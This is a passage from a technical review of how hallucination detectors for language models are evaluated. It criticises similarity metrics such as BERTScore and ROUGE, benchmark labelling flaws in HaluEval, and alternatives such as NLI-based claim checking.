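A high BERTScore can also mean almost nothing on its own. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined research that tries to reconstruct the words a person hears from recordings of brain activity. Without using any brain data, they scored fixed phrases against the sentences people had heard. "The the" got a BERTScore F1 of 0.868, and "I don't know" got 0.800. Both had word error rates above 0.95, meaning they got almost none of the original wording right.

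An earlier study reported a score of about 0.84 for text decoded from real brain recordings, which is lower than the score for "the the". The comparison is rough because the scores come from different studies, but a score of 0.84 can't show that a system extracted any information from the brain.

The fixed phrases seem to do well largely because BERTScore's scores fall in a narrow range. If these scores come from roberta-large, random sentence pairs would get about 0.83. After rescaling, "the the" would score about 0.22, the decoded text 0.05 and "I don't know" −0.18. "The the" probably scores highest because "the" is so common that both of its tokens often have a nearly exact match in the reference.

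High system-level agreement with human ratings of translations doesn't show that a metric can recognise output unrelated to its input. The WMT contests didn't test this, because the systems were all built to translate the text they were given. A brain-decoding study needs to report how fixed phrases score on its own test sentences, because only the improvement over those scores could come from brain data.

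### When similarity supplies the answer key

Researchers also use similarity metrics to label answers for testing other hallucination detectors. A language model answers questions from a dataset, and a metric compares each answer with a short reference. Answers that score below a threshold count as hallucinations. The researchers then measure how well a detector, which doesn't see the reference, predicts those labels.

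If the labels are systematically wrong, detectors that share the same bias score higher on the test. Suppose a test has ten short correct answers, ten short wrong ones, ten long correct ones and ten long wrong ones. The metric gives every long answer a low score because the references are short, so it labels all 20 long answers as hallucinations and all 20 short ones as correct. A detector that only measures length then has an AUROC of 1 against these labels, but 0.5 against the truth.

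In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) examined ROUGE, which many studies of hallucination detectors use to label answers as correct or hallucinated. At the usual threshold of 0.3, ROUGE labelled answers longer than 100 tokens as hallucinations whether or not they were correct. The researchers also had people check 200 answers, many of them chosen because ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. ROUGE caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it labelled as hallucinations were wrong. The LLM judge also caught 96%, and 74% of its hallucination labels were right.

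They then retested several detectors with labels from the LLM judge. These are some of the AUROCs for answers by Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, to questions that people had typed into Google:

| Detector | ROUGE labels | LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely an answer is under the probabilities of the model that wrote it. Eigenscore and semantic entropy measure how much several answers to the same question differ. The paper reports perplexity's drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

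For Llama, the other model tested, however, perplexity's average AUROC over three datasets rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. The inflation therefore depends on which model wrote the answers, perhaps because Mistral's answers differed more from the references in length or format. Giving both models examples of the expected answer format generally narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels.

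Length explains part of the inflated results. Mistral's Eigenscores correlated with answer length at 0.894. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers up to four times, the AUROC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on the Google questions, although the answers contained no new information. Length does have some relation to accuracy, since answers the LLM judge labeled wrong also tended to be longer. But under ROUGE labels, a detector can score higher by tracking length even where length is unrelated to accuracy.

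Replacing ROUGE with BERTScore wouldn't have solved the problem. Janiak and colleagues measured how well each metric predicted an LLM judge's labels, and BERTScore's AUROCs were 0.769 for Llama and 0.730 for Mistral, lower than ROUGE's 0.878 and 0.825. These figures measure agreement with another automatic method, which also makes mistakes.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared BERTScore with human labels for 900 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81 on a subset of the answers. BERTScore's agreement with the human labels was 0.32 to 0.49, depending on which of three models had written the answers, even though Valjakka and colleagues chose the threshold for each model using human-labelled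 answers from that model. On one model's 300 answers, BERTScore wrongly labelled 50 as hallucinations and missed 51 real ones.

Some of the errors occur because metrics compare answers with a short reference. Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reference is "Jane Austen". One answer adds, correctly, that the novel appeared in 1813, and another gives the year as 1831. The reference contains no year, so it gives a metric no basis for preferring the correct date.

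Studies have also used sentence embeddings to decide whether an answer is correct. Valjakka and colleagues cite a 2024 detector study that counted an answer as correct if its embedding similarity to the reference was above 0.5, and another that required a cosine similarity above 0.9. Under either rule, a short answer that names the wrong weekday could count as correct because its embedding is close to that of the right answer. The evaluation would then penalize a detector that rightly flagged the error.

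## Detecting fabricated details in real model output

In most of the tests so far, people or programs inserted the errors. Errors that language models make come mixed with ordinary differences in wording and length. Embedding scores detect these errors fairly well in some collections and no better than guessing in others. The worst result is a false positive rate of 100%, but it comes from a benchmark whose wrong answers ChatGPT wrote on request, and other methods also failed that test.

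### BERTScore and its rivals in 2022

*TRUE* compared BERTScore's precision with other methods on texts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. These are the AUROCs for four collections of summaries and chatbot replies, and the average over nine collections:

| Collection | BERTScore | Shared words | NLI model | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK (news summaries) | 0.843 | 0.761 | 0.894 | 0.878 |
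| QAGS, CNN/DM summaries | 0.691 | 0.638 | 0.821 | 0.835 |
| QAGS, XSum summaries | 0.495 | 0.511 | 0.838 | 0.709 |
| BEGIN (chatbot replies) | 0.879 | 0.864 | 0.826 | 0.797 |
| Average of nine | 0.714 | 0.638 | 0.815 | 0.807 |

The NLI model was very large, with 11 billion parameters, but a smaller version still averaged 0.768.

BERTScore's good result on FRANK overstates how well it detects fabricated details, because a metric can do well on FRANK just by distinguishing XSum summaries from CNN/DM summaries. QAGS keeps the two kinds separate, and BERTScore falls to 0.691 on one and to chance level on the other.

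On the BEGIN dataset, BERTScore beat every other method, but counting shared words worked almost as well. *TRUE* explains that faithful replies in BEGIN share far more words with their sources than unfaithful ones do, and that the gap is smaller in the other datasets.

### When flagging everything looks accurate

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested BERTScore on a larger version of BEGIN with replies from three sets of conversations. The score, which they call Knowledge-BERTScore, compares each reply with the passage of knowledge the chatbot received. At its best-performing threshold, it flagged all but 5 of about 10,350 replies.

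About 83% of the replies in one of the three sets were unfaithful, so flagging every reply was right about 83% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues call this kind of success a mirage. The metric also seemed to agree with much better detectors, but only because they too flagged most replies.

This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.879 in *TRUE*. Generic replies may explain part of the difference, since Kulkarni and colleagues left them out and *TRUE* counted them as inconsistent. A reply such as "That sounds interesting" has little in common with any source, so a similarity metric detects it easily.

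Generic replies don't explain why the ranking looks worse than guessing, though. On replies about Wikipedia topics, the area under Knowledge-BERTScore's precision-recall curve was 0.43. Guessing would score the share of positive cases, which is about 0.61 here if unfaithful replies are the positives, rather than the 0.50 given in the paper. Reading the similarity scores in the wrong direction would produce a result like this, so someone should check the direction before relying on the result.

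### Wrong answers written on request

Kulkarni and colleagues also used HaluEval, a benchmark that many studies of hallucination detectors rely on. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built it from 30,000 questions, dialogues and news articles with correct responses. For each item, they told ChatGPT to write two plausible but wrong responses and then choose the more convincing one. For example, one question asks which political party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative", and ChatGPT's wrong answer is "Labour Party".

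ChatGPT therefore didn't make these errors spontaneously. HaluEval does contain spontaneous errors in a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests, and human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of them. But those responses have no source document to check against, and they aren't typical, because Li, Cheng and colleagues used BERTScore to select the requests for which three ChatGPT responses differed most.

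The benchmark may also label some correct answers as hallucinations because of the way responses were selected from pairs that were meant to be wrong. For the questions, ChatGPT was told to select the "best and correct answer". If one of the two was right, ChatGPT would probably have picked it.

Janiak and colleagues found that the wrong responses in HaluEval also tend to be longer. The correct answers to the questions came from an existing dataset and are often only a few words long, while the instruction allowed ChatGPT's wrong answers about five extra words. A detector can therefore do well by recognising length or ChatGPT's style.

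Knowledge-BERTScore classified 76% of the answers to the questions correctly, compared with 66% for a GPT-4o-mini judge. The published counts imply that it caught about 77% of the wrong answers and flagged about 25% of the right ones, while the judge caught 53% and flagged 21%. This comparison favors BERTScore because Kulkarni and colleagues chose its threshold using the same answers. On HaluEval's dialogues, the judge was right 74% of the time and BERTScore 60%.

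### Conclusions drawn from negated evidence

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested BERTScore on longer and more recent model output. The researchers gave language models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, and asked them to write each meta-analysis's conclusion. In one version of the test, the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, and all the models wrote false conclusions based on the false evidence.

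BERTScore's F1 compared each conclusion with the published one, and a panel of three LLM judges rated it from 0 to 5:

| Model | BERTScore, correct evidence | BERTScore, negated evidence | Judges, correct evidence | Judges, negated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
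| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

For four of the six models, the conclusions drawn from negated evidence scored higher. The differences are no larger than one standard error, so BERTScore didn't distinguish the two kinds of conclusion, but this doesn't show that it tends to score false conclusions higher.

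The scores had little room to fall. If Ha and colleagues used the default English model, randomly paired sentences would score about 0.83, and even the conclusions drawn from correct evidence scored barely above that. Conclusions that the models wrote without any abstracts scored 0.830 to 0.850. BERTScore was therefore insensitive to almost everything in this test, not just to negation.

The test also measures whether a conclusion agrees with a reference, not whether the source supports it. If a conclusion accurately summarises the negated abstracts, a good support checker given those abstracts as its source should accept it, even though the conclusion is medically wrong.

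### How conformal calibration sets a threshold

Sinha tested similarity as a working detector, with a threshold meant to catch 95% of fabricated answers. The method for setting it, conformal calibration, needs a set of n answers already known to be fabricated. Each gets a score for how well the source seems to support it, and the scores are put in order from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

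k = (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up

The detector then flags every new answer that scores at or below the threshold.

With 19 known fabrications, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. A new fabrication of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It is missed only if it ranks highest, which has a 1 in 20 chance, so the expected coverage is 95% however well the score detects fabrications. Sinha used 629 fabrications from HaluEval, so k was 599 and the 30 highest-scoring fabrications were above the threshold.

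This guarantee covers only fabricated answers. The threshold is set without using faithful answers, so the false positive rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. The guarantee also fails if the fabrications in real use differ from those in the calibration set. For example, a threshold calibrated on HaluEval wouldn't guarantee 95% coverage of a company chatbot's errors.

### From 0% to 100%

Sinha's main score averages three measures. One is the cosine between the answer and the closest sentence in the source, using the embedding model BGE. Another comes from an NLI model, and the third is the share of the answer's content words that overlap little with the source. The false positive rates at the 95% target were:

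| Test set | Where the errors came from | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in answers from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on request | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4, made errors when using documents | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 made errors in biographies | 50% |

OpenAI's larger embedding model text-embedding-3-large did no better than BGE.

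The 0% is unsurprising because an answer taken from another document is usually about something else. Sinha warns that artificial errors, such as swapped answers and replaced names, make detectors look better than they are. The warning applies to swapped answers, but in the controlled tests replaced names were among the hardest errors for similarity metrics to catch.

A detector that flags 95% of all answers at random has 95% coverage and a 95% false positive rate, so the 88% false positive rate on RAGTruth is only slightly better than guessing. That rate comes from 65 faithful texts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 77.2% to 94.5%. WikiBio has only about 19 faithful texts, so the interval around its 50% false positive rate would be roughly 30% to 70%.

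The 100% false positive rate on HaluEval is worse than guessing. If the scores of faithful and fabricated answers overlapped completely, as Sinha says they do, the rate would be about 95%. Actual coverage was 94.5%, so about 5.5% of the fabricated answers must have scored as better supported than every faithful answer in the test.

Wrong labels could explain part of this. The threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring fabrications, which are also the most likely to be correct answers with the wrong label. If 10% of the supposed fabrications were correct, even a perfect detector would have to flag about half of all correct answers to catch 95% of the supposed fabrications. *TRUE* found labelling errors in 10 of 100 examples sampled at random from its own collections. Checking HaluEval's highest-scoring fabrications by hand would show how much wrong labels affect the threshold.

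A mistake in the code is another possibility. The paper defines its scores so that a high value means a likely fabrication, but its threshold rule flags low values. Together, these would flag every faithful answer even if the detector perfectly separated faithful answers from fabricated ones. The rule works for scores that measure support, such as the NLI model's probability that an answer follows from the source. The 0% on swapped answers suggests that the experiments used the right direction at least there, so the mistake may be only in the write-up.

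### NLI and word overlap failed too

Sinha's title and conclusions are about embeddings, but the paper's HaluEval test can't show that embeddings have a special weakness, because all three measures had a false positive rate of 100% when used alone. Their AUROCs were 0.72 for cosine similarity, 0.81 for the NLI model and 0.65 for word overlap.

A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still have a false positive rate of 100% when it is set to catch nearly all fabrications. Suppose that 80% of fabricated answers score below every faithful answer and the other 20% score above every faithful answer. The AUROC is 0.80, and the detector can catch 80% of the fabrications with no false alarms. To catch 95%, it has to flag every faithful answer as well. Sinha rightly concludes that a good AUROC doesn't make a detector safe when nearly every error has to be caught.

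The NLI scores on HaluEval follow this pattern. They run from 0 (not supported) to 1 (supported), and Sinha reports these averages:

| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.933 | 0.201 |
| Fabricated | 0.415 | 0.461 |

For scores between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.461 is close to the maximum possible with that mean, so most fabricated answers must score near 0 or near 1. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 0.5 would catch between 52% and 65% of the fabrications and flag between 2% and 11% of the faithful answers. The NLI model is useless on HaluEval at a target of 95%, but it could be quite useful to someone willing to miss a third or more of the errors.

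### The judge caught fewer errors

Sinha's evidence that the task is solvable comes from a test of GPT-4o-mini (called GPT-4 in the abstract). The model received 200 HaluEval texts with their sources and answered only "faithful" or "hallucination" for each. It wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful texts (confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%). Sinha contrasts this with the 100% for embeddings.

But the judge caught only 67% of the fabrications, so it would also have failed the 95% target. At the same 67% coverage, the embedding methods had a false positive rate of about 78%, compared with 7% for the judge, so the judge is still much better. Its advantage over the NLI model is much smaller, because a threshold of 0.5 would give the NLI model nearly the same coverage and a similar false positive rate to the judge's.

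The 78% figure is puzzling because guessing would give 67% at that coverage, and a detector that does worse than guessing there is unlikely to have an AUROC of 0.72. The figure also contradicts the first version's conclusion that the rate stays above 90% at every setting.

Sinha posted the paper on December 17, 2025, and revised it the next day, and there was no further version by February 2026. The revision lists the judge's 7% in a column for 95% coverage and gives it an AUROC of 0.94. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of its coverage and the share of faithful texts it passes. With the first version's figures, that is

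(0.67 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.80

This is about the same as the NLI model's 0.81. The judge's estimated cost also changed, from about $0.10 per thousand queries in the first version to $15 in the revision, compared with $0.10 for the embedding-based detector. If the first figure is right, the detector's claimed 150-to-1 price advantage disappears.

No one seems to have repeated Sinha's experiment, but results from Kulkarni and colleagues are relevant. On HaluEval's questions, BERTScore caught about 77% of the errors with a false positive rate of about 25%, far below the 78% that Sinha reports at lower coverage. The same judge model, with a different prompt, caught fewer errors than in Sinha's test and raised more false alarms. The studies used different similarity scores and different samples, so neither refutes the other. But they show that results on HaluEval depend heavily on how researchers set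 up the test.

### Does better training hide errors?

Sinha argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would make newer models' errors harder to detect from similarity than GPT-3's. RLHF trains a model to give answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer fluent and confident ones. By this argument, the errors that remain after training are the most convincing.

This is plausible, but none of Sinha's experiments tests it. A test would compare errors by the same model before and after RLHF, on the same task. GPT-3's lower rate comes from WikiBio, which has a different task and very few faithful texts. On RAGTruth, where the models did the same kinds of tasks, every model family had a false positive rate between 86% and 89%. Sinha takes this as evidence that the problem affects all models, but it doesn't suggest that better training makes the problem worse.

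HaluEval can't show how RLHF affects ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes, because the paper instructed ChatGPT to make its errors plausible. Convincing errors in HaluEval show only that ChatGPT could follow those instructions.

Fabricated texts have the higher reported average fabrication score on both WikiBio and HaluEval, which contradicts Sinha's description of the WikiBio scores as reversed compared with those on HaluEval.

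### Traces of the request

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also reports high scores on HaluEval for methods based on the geometry of embeddings. These methods score 88% to 97% on HaluEval and other benchmarks whose errors a model wrote on request, but 69% to 78% on false answers written by a person. One of them learns a direction in the embedding space from examples instead of relying on cosine similarity alone. This fits the earlier finding that a trained probe can recover details that barely affect cosine similarity.

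According to the paper, a request for false content leaves a recognisable trace in the text, and a detector that scores 95% on HaluEval is probably picking up this trace. Chatbot users don't normally ask for false answers, so the trace would be missing in practice. The lower range may be closer to real performance, but it comes from a small English dataset written by one person. The errors a person invents may also differ from those a model makes when asked for a correct answer.

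Length can reveal errors in newer collections too. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about companies' financial filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Numbers appeared in 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones, so their presence hardly distinguished the two groups. A similarity score could perform well on such pairs just because longer answers contain more words without a close match in the source. It would lose that advantage if a summary had one wrong figure but was no longer than a faithful one.

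The signal can also disappear when right and wrong answers are equally relevant to the question. Marin proposes checking answers against retrieved documents with an index based on the angles between embeddings. The index failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Marin concludes that the angles measure whether an answer is on topic, not whether it is accurate.

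## Repairs to similarity scores and methods that check support instead

To address these failures, some researchers keep similarity scores but change what they compare or how a model learns similarity. Others replace the scores with models that judge whether the source supports each claim. Repairs to similarity scores reduce particular errors, such as missed negations, but do little for wrong names and numbers. Models that judge support suit the task better, but in late 2026 the leading ones still accept about a fifth of unsupported claims and reject a similar share of supported ones.

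### Comparing each sentence with the source

Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, argue that similarity metrics performed poorly because earlier studies often compared a summary with a reference summary instead of its source, and because BERTScore compares single tokens. Their metric, SBERTScore, represents each sentence in the summary and the source as one vector. It then calculates the score like BERTScore's precision, with sentences in place of tokens.

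Ye and colleagues tested it on news summaries from nine collections with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, with thresholds chosen on separate validation data:

| Metric | Compared with | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Reference summary | 0.500 |
| BERTScore | Source | 0.759 |
| SBERTScore | Reference summary | 0.499 |
| SBERTScore | Source, sentence by sentence | 0.779 |
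| SBERTScore | Source as a single text | 0.576 |
| SBERTScore, one average vector per text | Source | 0.512 |

Comparing summaries with the source article instead of a reference summary accounted for nearly all of the improvement. A reference summary leaves out most of the article, so a correct statement may have nothing to match. Comparing sentences instead of words added only 0.02. Treating the source as a single text did badly, partly because 46% of the articles exceeded the model's length limit and were cut off. Averaging the sentence vectors avoids that problem but did even worse, as expected from how averaging works.

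Ye and colleagues also compared SBERTScore with methods built on NLI and on question answering. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | CNN/DM | XSum | All summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.767 | 0.738 | 0.832 |
| SBERTScore | 0.804 | 0.653 | 0.851 |
| SummaC-ZS (NLI) | 0.759 | 0.607 | 0.836 |
| SummaC-Conv (NLI with extra training) | 0.796 | 0.654 | 0.857 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.883 |

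Every method scores higher on the mixture than on either part, perhaps because a method can gain on the mixture by telling the two datasets apart, as in *FRANK*. The separate columns are more informative. SBERTScore scores higher than BERTScore on one dataset and much lower on the other. Ye and colleagues suspect that SBERTScore does badly on XSum because the summaries there usually have one sentence, which leaves nothing to average.

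SBERTScore is fast because an embedding model processes each sentence once, while an NLI model has to process every pair of summary and source sentences. SBERTScore took 67 seconds to score 1,000 summaries, compared with 207 for SummaC-ZS and 1,914 for QuestEval, another question-answering method.

In CNN/DM summaries with labelled error types, SBERTScore caught 59% of the wrong noun phrases that came from outside the article, but only 45% of those made from the article's own words. It also flagged 48% of the correct summaries, so it did no better than chance on errors made from the article's own words. BERTScore caught 66% of these errors but also flagged 66% of the correct summaries, and SummaC-ZS did no better. These rates look low compared with balanced accuracies of about 0.7 on CNN/DM, perhaps because only four of the nine collections have error labels.

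Ye and colleagues also tried four sentences about rainy days. The original was "I like rainy days because they make me feel relaxed", and the cosines with it were:

| Compared sentence | BERTScore | SBERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase ("enjoy", "calm") | 0.988 | 0.975 |
| Negated version ("don't like", "don't make") | 0.984 | 0.720 |
| "I enjoy listening to music at rainy days" | 0.915 | 0.701 |

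SBERTScore clearly separates the paraphrase from the negation here. Ye and colleagues consider the closeness of the last two scores a weakness, because the sentence about music doesn't contradict the original. But this isn't a problem for checking support, since the original supports neither sentence. However, one example with two negations is weak evidence of how the metric treats a single missing "not".

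Requiring summaries to pass both SBERTScore and QuestEval raised balanced accuracy slightly, to 0.784, compared with 0.779 for SBERTScore alone and 0.758 for QuestEval alone. In one case, an article reported that the footballer Steve Sidwell, whose contract was about to expire, hoped to sign a new deal with Brighton. The summary said that he wanted to stay "until the end of the season". QuestEval passed the summary, probably because the article contains all of the summary's main phrases, but SBERTScore gave it 0.610, below the threshold.

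### Taking the worst sentence

SBERTScore still averages sentence scores, so an error counts for less in a longer summary. A simple change is to use the lowest sentence score instead. Suppose all ten sentences of a summary would match the source at 0.95, but an error in one lowers its score to 0.85. The average drops by 0.01, while the lowest score drops by 0.10.

The change doesn't help when a wrong sentence closely resembles the right one. In the Oslo example, suppose "Twelve withdrew because of seizures" matches its source sentence at 0.94. Candidate B's other sentence is an exact copy, so B averages 0.97 and its worst score is 0.94. Candidate A, the faithful summary, combines facts from both source sentences into one sentence and might match either of them at only 0.80, so B would score higher on both the average and the worst score.

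Taking the minimum sentence score also penalises longer summaries. If the sentences of faithful summaries have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score averages about 0.86 in a three-sentence summary and about 0.82 in a ten-sentence one. A threshold that suits short summaries would then flag many long ones that contain no mistakes.

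### Training on near-copies

If embedding models miss small edits because their training data rarely includes them, developers could add such edits to the data. Ralev and colleagues tried this with four search models. They trained one version of each on 100,000 questions from Natural Questions, each paired with a right and a wrong passage. A second version also trained on about 24,000 sentences, each paired with a near-copy that had a different meaning. The edits flipped a negation, swapped words or attributes, or reversed a spatial relation.

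They then tested both versions on NanoBEIR, a collection of small search tests whose data the models had not trained on. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results.

| Model | Ordinary training | With near-copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
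| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The share of searches with a relevant document in first place fell by 12% to 13% for the three small models and by 44% for the larger one. In return, the models gave clearly lower similarity scores to sentences with a flipped negation or spatial relation, though the benefit for swapped words was less clear.

Ralev and colleagues see this as the conflict that Kang and colleagues predicted with their geometric argument, between grouping texts by topic and separating texts with the same words. The training examples are another possible cause. For each near-copy, the "right" match was the original sentence, word for word, and never a reworded version. This may have taught the models that only exact copies count, which would hurt search by itself. The 40% drop may also reflect one model and a training run of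 a few minutes more than it reflects larger models in general.

Still, Deng's training on PAWS, which does include paraphrases, also made embedding models worse on ordinary questions, so some loss in performance seems likely. Anyone who only needs a checker could accept that loss and keep a separate model for search.

### Reading the whole table of similarities

In a second experiment, Ralev and colleagues kept the token vectors but computed the score from them differently. A search first retrieved 100 candidates by cosine similarity. A second program then built BERTScore's table of token cosines and computed a new score from it.

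The best-known rule for this step is MaxSim, which search engineers use to reorder results. It is BERTScore's recall with the query in place of the reference. Its weakness shows in a small table with invented cosines and fixed word vectors, where the query is "dog bit man" and the candidate is "man bit dog":

| | man | bit | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **bit** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
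| **man** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The highest value in every row is 1, so MaxSim is 1, the same as for a copy. But the 1s in this table run from the top right to the bottom left, while in a copy's table they run from the top left to the bottom right. MaxSim discards these positions, but a program that takes the whole table as input can use them.

Ralev and colleagues compared MaxSim with a small transformer and a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns. With the embedding model left unchanged, MaxSim was best at reordering search results. But on 5,964 edited sentences held out of training, it scored near-copies almost as high as identical text, while both learned networks scored them far lower. The transformer did best on spatial edits when it was trained together with the embedding model, and that combination also improved search the most.

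This is good evidence that BERTScore's matching rule discards useful information. It is weaker evidence that the detector works, because the test contained only sentences whose meaning had changed. A network that gave a low score to everything except exact copies would also have done very well. The test edits were also of the same kinds as the training edits, and none was a wrong date or name.

### Metrics that learn negation

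Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, focused on negation errors. They wrote a program that adds or removes a verbal negation, and combined its output with existing collections to make 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them paraphrases and half negated. They added human-rated translations so that models trained on the data would still learn about other errors.

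They used this data to train two models, NegMPNet and NegBLEURT. NegMPNet compares sentence embeddings by cosine similarity. NegBLEURT is a version of BLEURT, a metric that reads the candidate and reference together and predicts a quality score directly. The figures below come from *DEMETR* and give the score drop for each error as a share of the drop for an empty text.

| Change | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
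|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Different name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Different number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Negation now counts almost as much as deleting the whole text in NegBLEURT. The effect on antonyms suggests that the models learned more than to look for the word "not". Numbers barely improved, and NegMPNet became only a third as sensitive to a different name as the model it came from. (NegBLEURT started from a much smaller model than BLEURT-20, so not every difference between those two columns comes from the new training data.)

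Search quality fell here too, with MPNet's average over 20 search tests dropping from 43.10 to 36.12. One of the largest losses was on ArguAna, where the score fell from 46.52 to 19.51. The task there is to find the best counterargument to an argument, and a model trained to move contradictory texts apart should be bad at that.

Cao avoided the loss by leaving the embedding model alone and giving more weight to the vector entries that respond most to negation. For each entry k, Cao measured how much more it added, on average, to the similarity of a paraphrase than to that of a negated sentence. Calling that difference v(k), the new weight is

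weight(k) = exp(a × v(k)) / (sum of exp(a × v(j)) over all entries j)

Increasing a shifts more weight to the entries that separate paraphrases from negations. A system can use these weights when negation matters and ordinary cosine similarity for search.

On sentences with a simple negation, the reweighting raised the average accuracy of eight models from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. The same weights helped less on a harder test, where a sentence may contain both a negation and an antonym, so that "not closed" means "open". Accuracy there rose from 58.6% to 61.0%, and guessing would score 33.3%. Weights fitted on 200 examples from the harder test itself raised accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7%.

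So the vectors held usable information about negation that plain cosine similarity underused, as the probes on image-text models also suggested. But the weights have to match the kind of negation, and Cao didn't test them on dates or names. Correcting for shared wording is another approach, but the formula for it in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* failed on separately written texts.

### How an NLI model reads B and C

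An NLI model takes the source and a statement as one input and returns the probabilities that the source supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. Because the model processes both texts together, it can relate "seizures" to "headaches" directly instead of comparing two vectors computed separately. Unlike cosine similarity, its output also depends on which text is the source.

For the Oslo source, the right answer is "contradicts" for candidate B and "neither" for candidate C. Both fail because only the first answer counts as support. Candidate A should pass if the model encodes the necessary background knowledge.

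Dilution can return when the model reads a whole summary at once. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) tested an NLI model on complete news articles and summaries from QAGS. Its flags were correct 83% of the time, but it found only 52% of the faulty summaries.

### Splitting a text into claims

The system that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, HallDetect, first has a language model list the separate claims in a text. It cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 passages of different sizes. An NLI model checks every claim against every passage, and the claim's score is

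score = (highest probability of support) − (highest probability of contradiction)

The two probabilities may come from different passages. With invented probabilities, the Oslo claims might score as follows:

| Claim | Support | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 120 adults. | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Twelve withdrew because of seizures. (B) | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.93 |
| Most of the adults were women. (C) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

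HallDetect flags a text if any claim scores 0 or less, so the seizure claim gets B flagged however many correct claims surround it. If all n claims score above 0, the system flags the text when the geometric mean of their scores (the nth root of their product) is below 0.5.

Under this rule, the correct claims in a long text can outweigh an added detail, though not a contradicted one. If C has four correct claims at 0.95 and the invented one at 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.38 and the result is 0.62, so HallDetect flags it. A summary with seven correct claims and the same invented one gets 0.46 and passes.

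*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) closes the gap with a stricter rule, accepting a statement only if the checker finds every part of it supported. This rule causes more false alarms as texts get longer. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of faithful texts with ten claims, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

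HallDetect found 96% to 100% of the faulty QAGS summaries, depending on which language model split the summaries into claims. Between 58% and 64% of the summaries it flagged were faulty. F1, which combines the two rates, was 0.73 to 0.77, compared with 0.64 for NLI on the whole text. Oukelmoun and colleagues point out that HallDetect differs from that baseline in using both claims and passages, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

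HallDetect's results were weaker elsewhere. On summaries of dialogues, only about 21% to 22% of its flags were right. On biomedical questions, plain cosine similarity between source and answer had an F1 of 0.60, while HallDetect ranged from 0.46 to 0.67. Pronouns were the main source of mistakes. A claim such as "they withdrew" loses its meaning when the passage identifying "they" is somewhere else, and the NLI model may then classify it as a contradiction.

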